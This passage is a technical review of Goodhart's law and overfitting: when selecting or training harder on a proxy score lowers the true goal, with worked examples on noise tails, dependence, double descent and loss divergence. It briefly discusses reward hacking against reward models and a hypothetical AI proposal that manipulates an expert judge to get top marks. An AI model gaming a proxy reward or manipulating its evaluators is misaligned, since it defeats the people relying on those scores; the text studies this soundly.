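The claim that a system is "worse than doing nothing" depends on what doing nothing means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theorists often compare an AI system with the best possible one, although a system can fall short of the best and still be beneficial. They call a system beneficial if it does better than the baseline value, which is the value that would result if nobody deployed it, and detrimental if it does worse. Net harm can be small, since a robot that knocks over a vase may fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe.

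The baseline can also be a working system. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies reward hacking, in which an AI system does well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. Its definition sets two conditions. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward under a base policy, meaning an existing way of choosing actions, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. The first condition rules out absurd proxies such as −G, which nobody would mistake for a measure of G, even though maximizing it would lower G. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, the true reward is a short total commute, and the base policy is a model of how people drive.

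Net harm is much easier to produce when the baseline is already competent. Suppose developers want to replace a classifier that is 76% accurate, and the new one peaks at 80% but falls to 74% with further training. Deploying the 74% version would do harm compared with keeping the old classifier. For a law about optimization, the natural baseline is the point where optimization of the proxy began. For a new classifier, this is the untrained network. If developers train a language model to score well with a reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people prefer), the baseline is the language model before that training.

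Some definitions of reward hacking don't use a baseline. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Even a drop in expected true reward from 80 to 79 would violate this condition. The condition also applies to any two policies, including ones that training would never produce, so a proxy can fail it even if training on that proxy never lowers the true reward in practice.

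### Plateau, decline and net harm

Because "weak" and "strong" have many meanings, it is clearer to say whether the goal reached a plateau, declined from its peak, or ended in net harm, meaning below its level before any optimization of M. In the comparison, the first curve declines to its starting level but not below it, so it doesn't show net harm, and the second curve doesn't reach a plateau.

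To confirm a plateau or a decline, researchers have to estimate G itself at several levels of optimization pressure. Even then, a flat stretch confirms a plateau only over the range they tested, because G might later rise or fall. A widening gap between training and test scores does not confirm any of the three claims, because the test score may still be rising. A vanishing correlation among the top candidates does not confirm them either, as the normal case shows.

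Small declines can be misleading, because the optimizer's curse also affects the search for a peak. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy stays at 80%, and its developers check it 20 times, each time on 1,000 fresh images. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 82.4% on average. By the final check, accuracy will usually seem to have fallen by two or three points, though it hasn't changed. Reusing the same test images makes the errors in the scores more alike, which reduces the apparent decline. It is more reliable to find the peak with one set of images and measure the decline with another.

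To confirm net harm, researchers also need the starting value of G, measured in the same units. A graph that begins after the first thousand training steps may show G falling steeply, but it can't show whether the model ended up worse than it started.

Mathematical results are also limited, because they can establish what must eventually happen under stated assumptions, but it may take more pressure than people ever apply. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, where both G and ξ can take extreme values, the harmful effect begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million. Someone choosing the best of 1,000 would see the goal improve with stricter selection. Experiments cover realistic amounts of pressure, but a single experiment can show only that a decline or net harm is possible. Sohl-Dickstein claims that the decline is extremely general, and testing this would require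 many different tasks and models, including those where nothing went wrong.

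## When does selecting harder on a flawed score lower the true value?

Whether stricter selection on M raises or lowers G depends on how often the discrepancy ξ takes extreme values and on whether ξ is related to G. If ξ and G are independent, all the cases follow from one formula.

### What happens when the cutoff rises

Suppose a developer has a large pool of candidates and keeps those with an M of at least m. A candidate with goal value g passes if its discrepancy is at least m − g. If ξ is independent of G, the share of survivors with goal value g is therefore proportional to:

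(share of the pool with goal value g) × P(ξ ≥ m − g)

With a cutoff of 2, for example, a candidate with G = 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 1 to pass, and a candidate with G = 0 needs at least 2. Better candidates can pass with a smaller discrepancy, so they are more likely to pass.

Now suppose the developer raises the cutoff a little. The effect on the average goal depends on which survivors drop out. Among those with goal value g, the proportion that drops out per unit of increase in m is:

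h(m − g) = (density of ξ at m − g) ÷ P(ξ ≥ m − g)

Statisticians call h the hazard rate. In a study of lifespans, it is the death rate at a given age among people who have reached that age.

The survivors with the lowest goal values needed the largest discrepancies. If the hazard rate h rises with the discrepancy, these candidates drop out fastest and the average goal value rises. If h is constant, good and bad candidates drop out at the same rate and the average doesn't change. If h falls with the discrepancy, the better candidates drop out faster and the average falls. Normal, exponential and power-law noise are standard examples of rising, constant and falling hazard rates, respectively.

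### Normal noise

Let G be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ξ be normal with mean 0 and variance ε². Among candidates with a score of exactly m, the density of g is proportional to exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(m − g)²/2ε²). Completing the square turns this into a normal density, whose mean is:

E[G given M = m] = m/(1 + ε²)

On average, G rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of M when the noise has half the goal's standard deviation, and by only 0.2 points when the noise has twice the goal's standard deviation. Even in the second case, average G rises without limit as M increases.

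*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains this by how quickly a normal distribution thins out. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high M is therefore much more likely to come from a fairly high G and a fairly high ξ together than from either one alone.

M also stays useful for ranking the survivors until selection becomes very strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang place the limit at roughly the top exp(−1/(2ε²)) of candidates. If ε is 0.25, the correlation between M and G in the whole pool is 0.97, and the limit is about the top one in 3,000 candidates.

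### Exponential noise

Now let G be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let ξ follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that P(ξ ≥ x) = exp(−λx). For any cutoff above 1, the weight on goal value g is:

exp(−λ(m − g)) = exp(−λm) × exp(λg)

The cutoff appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every candidate and so cancels out. Raising m from 1 to 100 removes nearly all the survivors without changing the mix of goal values among those that remain. Averaging g with weight exp(λg) gives the height of the plateau:

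E[G given M ≥ m] = 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ

With a rate of 10, the average goal rises to about 0.90 when the developer keeps the top 10% of candidates, and stricter selection doesn't raise it further. With a rate of 1, the noise is ten times as large, and the average goal levels off at about 0.58, only slightly above the pool's average of 0.5.

### Power-law noise

Under a power law, the chance of a large discrepancy shrinks much more slowly. Let ξ have density proportional to x^(−3.5) above a minimum value η. Then P(ξ ≥ x) = (η/x)^2.5, and the hazard rate is 2.5/x. Raising the cutoff from 2 to 2.01 removes about 2.5% of the survivors whose goal value is close to 1 but only about 1.25% of those whose goal value is close to 0.

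For cutoffs above 1 + η, the minimum value cancels out of the average goal, though it still affects how many candidates pass. With G again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η = 0.01, the results are:

| Cutoff m | Candidates kept | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

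Even though M and G have a correlation of 0.999 in this pool, selecting hard enough on M still erases nearly all of the gain in G. The developer would have to search very hard to see this happen.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also explain why the correlation among the survivors turns negative. A survivor with goal value g beats the cutoff m by (m − g)/1.5 on average, so survivors with lower goal values tend to have higher scores. With a cutoff of 2, the average score is 3.33 for survivors with G = 0 and 2.67 for those with G = 1. For small discrepancies and a density exponent near 4, the correlation can reach about −0.5.

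The correlation between M and G in the whole pool doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs. For example, if the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 whatever the noise's shape. If the noise is normal, the average goal rises without limit as selection gets harder. If it is exponential, its rate is 2 and the average levels off at 2. If it follows the power law above, the average eventually returns to 0.

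### How heavy does the tail have to be?

The exponential distribution is the boundary between noise that lets the goal keep rising and noise that makes it fall back. Suppose the densities of G and ξ both shrink like exp(−x^c), and a candidate has a total score of 100. If c is 2, the sum in the exponent is 50² + 50² = 5,000 when the score is split evenly and 10,000 when it all comes from one source, so the even split is far more likely. If c is 1/2, the sum is about 14 for the even split and only 10 for the single source, so the high score probably comes almost entirely from G or almost entirely from ξ. If c is 1, both sums are 100. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses this switch at c = 1 to separate cases where selection keeps producing some of each from cases where one source dominates.

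Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove one general result for light-tailed noise and one for heavy-tailed noise, assuming that G and ξ are independent. The light-tailed result requires P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) to approach zero as t grows, as it does for normal noise. Under that condition, if G has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average among the survivors grows without limit as selection gets harder. Exponential noise doesn't meet the condition, because its ratio stays constant.

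The result for heavy tails requires ξ to be subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one draw usually accounts for nearly all of it. G must also have a much lighter tail than ξ, with P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) shrinking faster than 1/t by at least some small power of t. Under these conditions, the average of G among the selected items returns to its value in the unselected pool as selection gets harder.

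The condition on G matters when both quantities have power-law tails. Suppose P(ξ > t) shrinks like t to the power −2.5 and P(G > t) like t to the power −3. The noise has the heavier tail, so nearly all the candidates that pass a high cutoff t do so because of noise. But a share proportional to 1/√t pass because their G is very high, about t. They add about √t to the average G, which therefore keeps growing as the cutoff rises. If P(G > t) shrinks like t to the power −4 instead, these candidates are too rare to keep the average up, and it returns to its value before selection.

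El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem for this case says that score and true value are negatively correlated among the top candidates whenever the noise has the heavier tail. But their proof that the correlation is negative covers only tails that differ by more than one power of t. When the tails differ by less, the same formula gives a positive correlation, which fits the growing average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed the average goal numerically for a goal between 0 and 1 and log-normal noise (noise whose logarithm is normal). As selection got harder, the average rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though they warn that rounding errors may have affected the figures. The general result implies that the second rise can't last. Log-normal noise is subexponential and a goal that never exceeds 1 has no upper tail, so the average must eventually return to 0.5.

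### Independent noise cannot cause net harm

In all these examples, the average goal never falls below its value in the unselected pool. This holds for any independent noise. Write w(g) for the weight P(ξ ≥ m − g), which never decreases as g rises. Draw two candidates at random from the pool, with goal values G₁ and G₂. The one with the higher goal value has at least as high a weight, so:

(G₁ − G₂) × (w(G₁) − w(G₂)) ≥ 0

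Averaging over all such pairs and multiplying out gives E[G × w(G)] ≥ E[G] × E[w(G)]. Dividing by E[w(G)] turns the left-hand side into the survivors' average goal:

E[G given M ≥ m] ≥ E[G]

This proof makes no assumption about the tails. It also covers taking the best of N candidates, or any other method in which a higher M never lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen. It doesn't cover picking only candidates with one particular score. If the measurement adds or subtracts exactly 10 at random, as in the earlier example, candidates with a score of 9.3 have below-average goal values even though the noise is independent.

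Under independence, then, selecting harder can lower the true value from its peak but can't cause net harm. Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic" for a complete return to the starting average. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and worried that an AI company could take the result as proof that its methods do no harm. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. A company whose safety training leaves a language model no safer than before has also had a bad outcome, even if it isn't net harm in the sense used here.

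### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Selection causes net harm only if worse candidates are more likely than better ones to have very large positive discrepancies. This can happen even without heavy-tailed noise. In the ten-action example from *Goodhart's Curse*, all the errors were normally distributed, but those for the bad actions were much larger.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that a small change can overturn the reassuring result for normal noise. The goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates with a goal value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all the others have no error. If every candidate had such errors, the average goal of the survivors would keep rising with the cutoff. Here it doesn't, because at a high cutoff nearly all the survivors come from the noisy group in the middle. The average approaches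 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because normal errors still favor the better candidates within that group, so the survivors' goal values concentrate near its upper limit.

A small change to this example produces net harm. Suppose the noisy candidates are those with goal values between −2 and −1, about 14% of the pool. The errors are still normal and average zero at every goal value, and the correlation between M and G in the whole pool is 0.80.

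| Cutoff m | Candidates kept | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 300 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,800 | −1.0 |

A developer who kept the top 3% would have good reason to trust this score, but keeping only the highest-scoring few out of several thousand would give worse results than choosing at random. A search of that size is feasible, unlike the one-in-28-million selection in the power-law example.

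Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* doubted that independence is a realistic assumption. One imagined an expert judging AI safety proposals. The expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but a proposal that uses superhumanly clever manipulation could get top marks whatever its quality. The largest errors would then be concentrated among manipulative proposals. Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption. They had made it to study the regressional form of Goodhart's law, where the proxy is the goal plus noise, though they considered the extremal form more important overall.

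### How bad can dependence make it?

If the discrepancy depends on the goal in a suitable way, selecting harder can lower the average goal without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with a goal G that is always negative, where −G follows an exponential distribution and G averages −1 before selection. The discrepancy has mean 0 and variance ε² at every goal value, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. At G = g its power-law exponent is 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best candidates and approaches 4 for the worst. As the cutoff rises, the survivors come increasingly from the worst candidates, and their average goal approaches minus infinity.

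The average falls extremely slowly, only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of m. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the goal, lowering the average from −1 to −10 takes a cutoff of very roughly 10⁴⁵. The theorem shows that harm can be unlimited even when means and variances match, but nobody could select hard enough to reproduce this example.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two other kinds of dependence. In one, G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cutoff:

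E[G given M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b, which makes a + c positive, so the average goal rises without limit. If b is larger, a + c can be negative, in which case the average goal falls without limit. But a + c is the covariance between M and G in the whole pool. So when M and G are jointly normal, selecting harder on M lowers the average goal only if the two were negatively correlated before any selection.

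Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude from the formula that a negative covariance between G and ξ improves the expected goal. This is true at a fixed cutoff, but the covariance also changes how many candidates pass that cutoff. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and a cutoff of 2, a developer keeps about 8% of candidates if c is 0.4 but only about 0.14% if c is −0.4, because M varies less when c is negative. If the developer keeps the same fraction in both cases, the average goal is higher when c is 0.4.

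The same issue affects a more surprising result about their example of the strong law, in which low goal values go with large discrepancies. G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and at each goal value g:

P(ξ > x) = exp(−g × ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x above η

Here b is no longer a variance but the density exponent of ξ over the whole pool, where ξ follows a power law. The proxy needn't look absurd at first. With b = 4 and η = 1, M and G have a correlation of about 0.65 before any selection. At high cutoffs, however, the average goal is close to zero:

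E[G given M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1)

A larger b makes the tail lighter and makes this expression shrink faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore report that the harm gets worse as the tail gets lighter, the opposite of what the results for independent noise would suggest. With η = 1 and a cutoff of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 if b is 3 and about 0.000001 if b is 4.

But the second cutoff selects harder, keeping about one candidate in a million, while the first keeps about one in 10,000. At high cutoffs, the fraction of candidates kept is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so the average goal roughly equals that fraction for any b. A lighter tail therefore makes the average goal fall faster as the cutoff score rises, but not as the fraction kept shrinks.

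A heavy tail in ξ can also be less dangerous than it looks, because selecting for high M does not favor a candidate that has a huge ξ but an ordinary M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that M might stay within narrow limits while G sometimes takes extremely low values. Since ξ = M − G, each of these disasters would produce a huge positive ξ. The danger depends on how often disasters occur among candidates whose scores are close to the maximum. This casts doubt on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's inference that the danger may depend mainly on which side of the goal's distribution has the thicker tail. They call the inference speculative because G and ξ would not be independent.

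Kwa and colleagues think that, in practice, a reward model's error is not independent of the true value. The reward models they examined gave scores that seemed light-tailed, and independent light-tailed errors would not make the true value fall. But other researchers had seen it fall when they optimized hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues favor dependence as the explanation, though they also mention that those earlier reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors.

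### How hard is it safe to select?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for when to stop. If M and G have a correlation of ρ in the whole pool, developers should keep no smaller a fraction of candidates than:

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, it would then be safe to select no more narrowly than about the top half, and with a correlation of 0.99, the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

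The right-hand side is ε, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the goal's. The rule comes from the cases with a goal between 0 and 1, independent noise, and a small ε, in which the trouble begins when the fraction kept is of roughly the same size as ε. "Roughly" leaves out a constant factor, and this factor matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas for these cases treat the variance of the goal as 1, but a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. Correcting this makes the noise smaller for a given correlation, so the trouble begins later:

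| Correlation in the pool | Rule of thumb | Plateau begins, exponential noise | Peak, power-law noise with exponent 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 48% | Top 14% | Top 10% |
| 0.99 | Top 14% | Top 4% | Top 3% |

Following the rule can mean stopping too early. With power-law noise and a correlation of 0.9, a developer who followed it would get an average goal of about 0.75, while one who kept the top 10% would get 0.90. With independent normal noise, there is no reason to stop. For correlations below about 0.71, the formula gives a fraction above 1, which would rule out any selection, even though selecting on a weakly correlated score with normal noise still raises the average goal.

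A weaker guarantee holds without any assumption about tails or independence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, keeping a fraction α of a pool can raise the average of ξ by at most √((1 − α)/α) of its standard deviations. Selection on M never lowers the average of M, and G = M − ξ, so:

E[G among those kept] ≥ E[G] − (standard deviation of ξ) × √((1 − α)/α)

Keeping the top half can therefore lower the average true value by at most one standard deviation of ξ compared with choosing at random, and keeping the top tenth by at most three. For the top thousandth, the limit is about 32 standard deviations. Mild selection on a score with small errors can't lower the average true value much, however the errors arise, but severe selection might.

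### Picking from a pool is not the same as training

All these results describe picking from a fixed pool. They fit a developer who trains many classifiers and keeps the best, or who samples many answers from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one. They describe gradient training less well, because it changes a single candidate step by step and can reach parameters that no realistic sample would contain. For example, a classifier that guesses randomly among ten labels has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting all 1,000 training images right, yet training can produce one that does. Measuring the discrepancy in a sample of random classifiers therefore reveals almost nothing about such a network.

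El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow for more sophisticated pools, such as networks trained for 100,000 steps from different random starting points. The theory then describes choosing among these partly trained networks, but not how another 100,000 steps would change any one of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open which distribution over parameters would be suitable for predicting overfitting.

Training can also lower the goal without any randomness or tails. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 0, and that:

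G = −(w − 1)²  
M = −(w − 3)²

Training on M moves w steadily from 0 to 3. The goal G rises from −1 to 0 as w reaches 1, then falls to −4. Training does net harm because improving M beyond w = 1 lowers G.

With many parameters, the comparison involves gradients. The gradient of a quantity points in the direction in which it rises fastest, and its length shows how steeply it rises. Write ∇ for the gradient. A small training step along ∇M changes G in proportion to:

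∇G · ∇M = |∇G|² + ∇G · ∇ξ

The term |∇G|² is never negative, so G falls only if the discrepancy increases in a direction sufficiently opposed to the goal. If the gradients of G and the discrepancy are at right angles, the step still improves G. The result doesn't depend on the hazard rate. It depends on whether the remaining ways to raise M also lower G, and we can't determine this from the distribution of ξ over a random pool.

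Thomas and Kwa defend threshold selection as a default model of training. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that gradient training has biases that make some solutions easier to reach, so nobody should assume it behaves like picking high scores. The reply was that these biases would have to favor a high G over a high ξ when the training signal contains only their sum, and that someone would have to engineer this. The reply also cited experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which training a language model and picking the best of many samples led to similar patterns of improvement and decline. Those experiments tested reward models, and the biases of the training method could matter much more for a classifier that fits its training images exactly.

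## Does fitting the training data more closely make predictions worse?

Fitting the training data more closely can make predictions worse, but the closeness of the fit doesn't determine how well a model predicts. Two models can both fit every training example exactly, yet one can predict well and the other far worse than a constant guess.

### The U-shaped curve

The traditional account of overfitting uses two quantities, bias and variance. Imagine that developers could draw many training sets of the same size, train the same kind of model on each, and compare the predictions for one new input. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. If we measure error by squared differences, the average error on a new example is:

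error = bias² + variance + σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the new example's label, which no model can predict.

A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias, because it misses the curve in much the same way whichever sample it is fitted to. A flexible curve with many parameters has low bias but high variance, because it fits the random noise in each sample. As developers add parameters, bias falls and variance rises, so the error on new data follows a U shape, first falling and then rising. The traditional advice is to stop adding parameters when that error is near its lowest point.

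Many modern neural networks predict well even though they have far more parameters than training examples and fit those examples exactly. The U-shaped curve implies that their error on new data should be high. To explain this, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed extending the U in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In their curve, error rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, then falls again as the model grows. They called this shape double descent.

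### Three models and ten points

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the peak with three models fitted to the same ten points. Each model predicts a number y from a number x using a weighted sum of fixed random functions of x, and training adjusts only the weights. The model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points but follows them smoothly. The one with 10,000 parameters passes through every point and is smooth in between. The one with 10 parameters also passes through every point, but only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere, so it would predict very badly for a new x.

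Linear regression shows why the middle model fails. Suppose there are n training examples, each with p independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². Least-squares regression finds the weights that minimize squared error on the training set.

When p is smaller than n, only one set of weights does this. If X is the table of features and ε the list of noise values, the fitted weights miss the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The variance of a prediction is the expected squared length of this miss, which equals σ² times the expected sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. With normal features, each of the p entries averages 1/(n − p − 1), so:

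variance = σ² × p/(n − p − 1), for p up to n − 2

When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero ends at the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the smallest-norm fit. The same calculation with n and p exchanged gives:

variance = σ² × n/(p − n − 1), for p from n + 2 upward

With 100 examples, the variance is about 1.0σ² at 50 parameters, 98σ² at 98, and 0.11σ² at 1,000. From 99 to 101 parameters, the average is infinite. Near this point, the model has just enough parameters to fit the noise, and in some samples doing so requires enormous weights. With 1,000 parameters, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm avoids enormous weights.

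The total error at 1,000 parameters can still be high even though the variance is low. A hundred examples span only 100 of the 1,000 possible directions for the weights, and the smallest-norm fit sets the weights to zero in the other 900. On average, the fit misses a share 1 − n/p (here 90%) of the squared length of the true weights, and the missing amount is its squared bias.

For a complete example, let 50 features matter equally and together contribute 5σ² to the variance of the labels, while any further features are irrelevant. A model with only 10 of the 50 must treat the rest as extra noise. The averages, in units of σ², are:

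| Parameters | Training error | Bias² | Variance | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| 102 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 101 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Fitting 98 or 102 parameters gives far worse predictions than always predicting zero. Fitting 1,000 parameters is slightly better than predicting zero, but much worse than using only the 50 features that matter. Double descent therefore doesn't guarantee that the largest model is the best, or even good.

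The dangerous range is also narrower than Sohl-Dickstein suggests. He expects trouble when the number of parameters is within a few orders of magnitude of the number of examples. In this regression, the variance exceeds σ² only between about 50 and 200 parameters, within a factor of two of the sample size. His figure compares 10 parameters with 10,000, so it doesn't show where the dangerous range ends.

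Every model with more than 100 parameters has zero training error, yet as parameters are added, the error on new data falls from 101 to 4.5 and then rises to 5.6. The proxy M is already at its maximum, so these changes can't come from optimizing M harder. They depend on which exact fit the training method selects from the many that score equally on M, which limits the analogy with Goodhart's law.

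Some researchers think double descent conflicts with the traditional U partly because of how parameters are counted. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that double descent appears only in the error on new inputs. It also reports that several double-descent curves become U-shaped when plotted against the effective number of parameters, which reflects how strongly predictions respond to the training labels. In the regression above, the smallest-norm fit with 1,000 parameters has about the same variance as an ordinary regression with 10.

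*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows that the peak can also make extra data harmful. For a model with 100 parameters, the variance rises from about 1.0σ² at 50 examples to 98σ² at 98 examples, then falls back to 1.0σ² at 200. It rises at first because the added examples bring the model closer to the point where it can only just fit all of them, even though more data usually reduces overfitting.

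### When is an exact fit harmless?

The model with 1,000 parameters did badly because its 950 irrelevant features varied as much as the useful ones, so the fit attributed much of the signal to them. If we replace them with 10,000 irrelevant features, each with a variance of only 1/10,000, the smallest-norm fit still has zero training error, but its error on new data falls to about 2.0σ², the same as for the model with only the 50 useful features.

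This is because the weak features together have enough variance to absorb whatever the useful features leave unexplained in each training label. A new example's list of values for the 10,000 weak features is nearly at right angles to every training example's list, so the noise absorbed in training adds less than 0.01σ² to the error of a new prediction.

In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues called this benign overfitting and worked out when it happens in linear regression. The variance of the smallest-norm fit is roughly proportional to:

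σ² × (k/n + n/R)

Here k is the number of directions with high variance, and R is the effective number of directions with low variance. Both fractions and the bias must be small, so the data must have few important directions and many unimportant ones compared with the number of examples. In the example above, n/R is only 0.01, but k/n is 0.5. Fitting the noise adds almost nothing to the prediction error, but learning 50 weights from 100 examples still adds about σ². That second part would shrink with more examples, provided the number of weak features grew even faster.

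Neil Mallinar and colleagues added a middle category, tempered overfitting, in 2022. As the training set grows, the error of a model that fits it exactly approaches the best possible error if the overfitting is benign, settles at a higher level if it is tempered, and grows without limit if it is catastrophic. For the kernel methods they studied, which predict by comparing new inputs with old ones, the category depends on how quickly the variance shrinks from one direction to the next. Overfitting is tempered if the variance shrinks as a power law and catastrophic if it shrinks much faster. They found that neural networks trained to an exact fit tend to be tempered.

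A simple case of tempered overfitting is a program that labels each new image by copying the label of the most similar training image. If 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, and different kinds of object never look alike, the program will mislabel about 10% of new images however many training images it has. Choosing the most common label among many similar training images would bring the error rate close to zero. On the scale used here, copying is worse than the best achievable result but far from net harm. If all the training labels were correct, copying would do no damage.

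### Double descent in neural networks

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that the peak also appears in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that it can appear as the network gets larger or trains for longer. The paper's illustrations use ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The experimenters deliberately mislabeled 15% of the training images and trained for up to 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

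With double descent over time, the error on new images falls, rises and then falls again during a single training run. A researcher who stopped measuring during the rise would report that predictions were getting worse, and would miss the later improvement that reverses at least part of it.

Wrong labels strongly affect these results. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that Nakkiran and colleagues found the effect most prominent with added label noise and less pronounced with early stopping. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), added label noise made the peak stronger and moved it toward larger models. But the peak did not appear in every case, and the paper concludes that it is not a universal feature of deep learning.

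Later work has made double descent look less mysterious and less important in practice. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to at least three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. This is probably because standard training methods already include regularization, which discourages extreme fits.

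No complete theory explains the shape yet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it largely to the variance term, as in the regression example. However, *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) warns that easily analyzed linear models don't show everything networks do, because a network's variance has several sources, including its random starting point and random sample of data. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, describes rigorous results for linear, random-feature and kernel models but no full account of neural networks.

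One recent advance concerns repeated passes over the same data. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, study random-feature models like those in Sohl-Dickstein's figure. Suppose that E such models learn from the same examples with different random features, and that we average their predictions. The expected error of the average is:

C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E

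C_self is the average squared error of one model, and C_cross is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. The difference between them measures how much the models disagree.

When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, C_self eventually grows in proportion to the square root of training time, while C_cross stays bounded. The expected error of a single model therefore grows without limit, even though the labels contain no noise. If the two numbers differ by a fixed ratio, the error stays bounded. These results support Sohl-Dickstein's account of the worst case, but they also confirm that it requires the number of parameters to be close to the number of examples.

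### Loss can diverge while accuracy holds

An overconfident classifier can have a high loss despite good accuracy, as in the earlier example with ten labels. Its answers can even stay the same during training while its loss grows without limit, as Sohl-Dickstein claims the goal often does.

In a task with two labels, the classifier gives each label a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probabilities. If the correct label's score is higher by c, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−c)) and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−c)). If its score is lower by c, the loss is ln(1 + exp(c)), which is close to c when c is large.

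Let the classifier be right on every training image and on 90% of new images, always with the same lead c. Once it has all the training images right, it can keep lowering its training loss just by increasing c:

| Lead c | Training loss | Loss on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.70 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 2.0 | 90% |
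| 100 | almost 0 | 10 | 90% |

The loss on new images is lowest at c = 2.2, where the classifier is 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. As c increases further, the loss from its mistakes keeps growing, while the loss from its correct answers is already so low that it can barely fall. An untrained classifier that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%. By the time c reaches 7, the trained classifier's loss is above 0.69, which is net harm by that measure, even though its accuracy has stayed at 90% throughout.

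The divergence can be very slow. At large c, the slope of the training loss is about exp(−c), so under plain gradient descent c grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Raising c from 7 to 20 would take more than 400,000 times as many steps as it took to reach 7. Other training methods can increase the scores faster, but "diverges to infinity" describes a limit that developers may never get close to.

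This kind of damage is also easy to undo. Dividing all the scores by the same number leaves every answer unchanged, and returning c to 2.2 brings the loss back to 0.33, so the classifier has lost nothing it had learned about the images. Real networks can also lose accuracy, especially when they fit wrong labels, but a rising loss alone doesn't show that they have.

### Repeated training text

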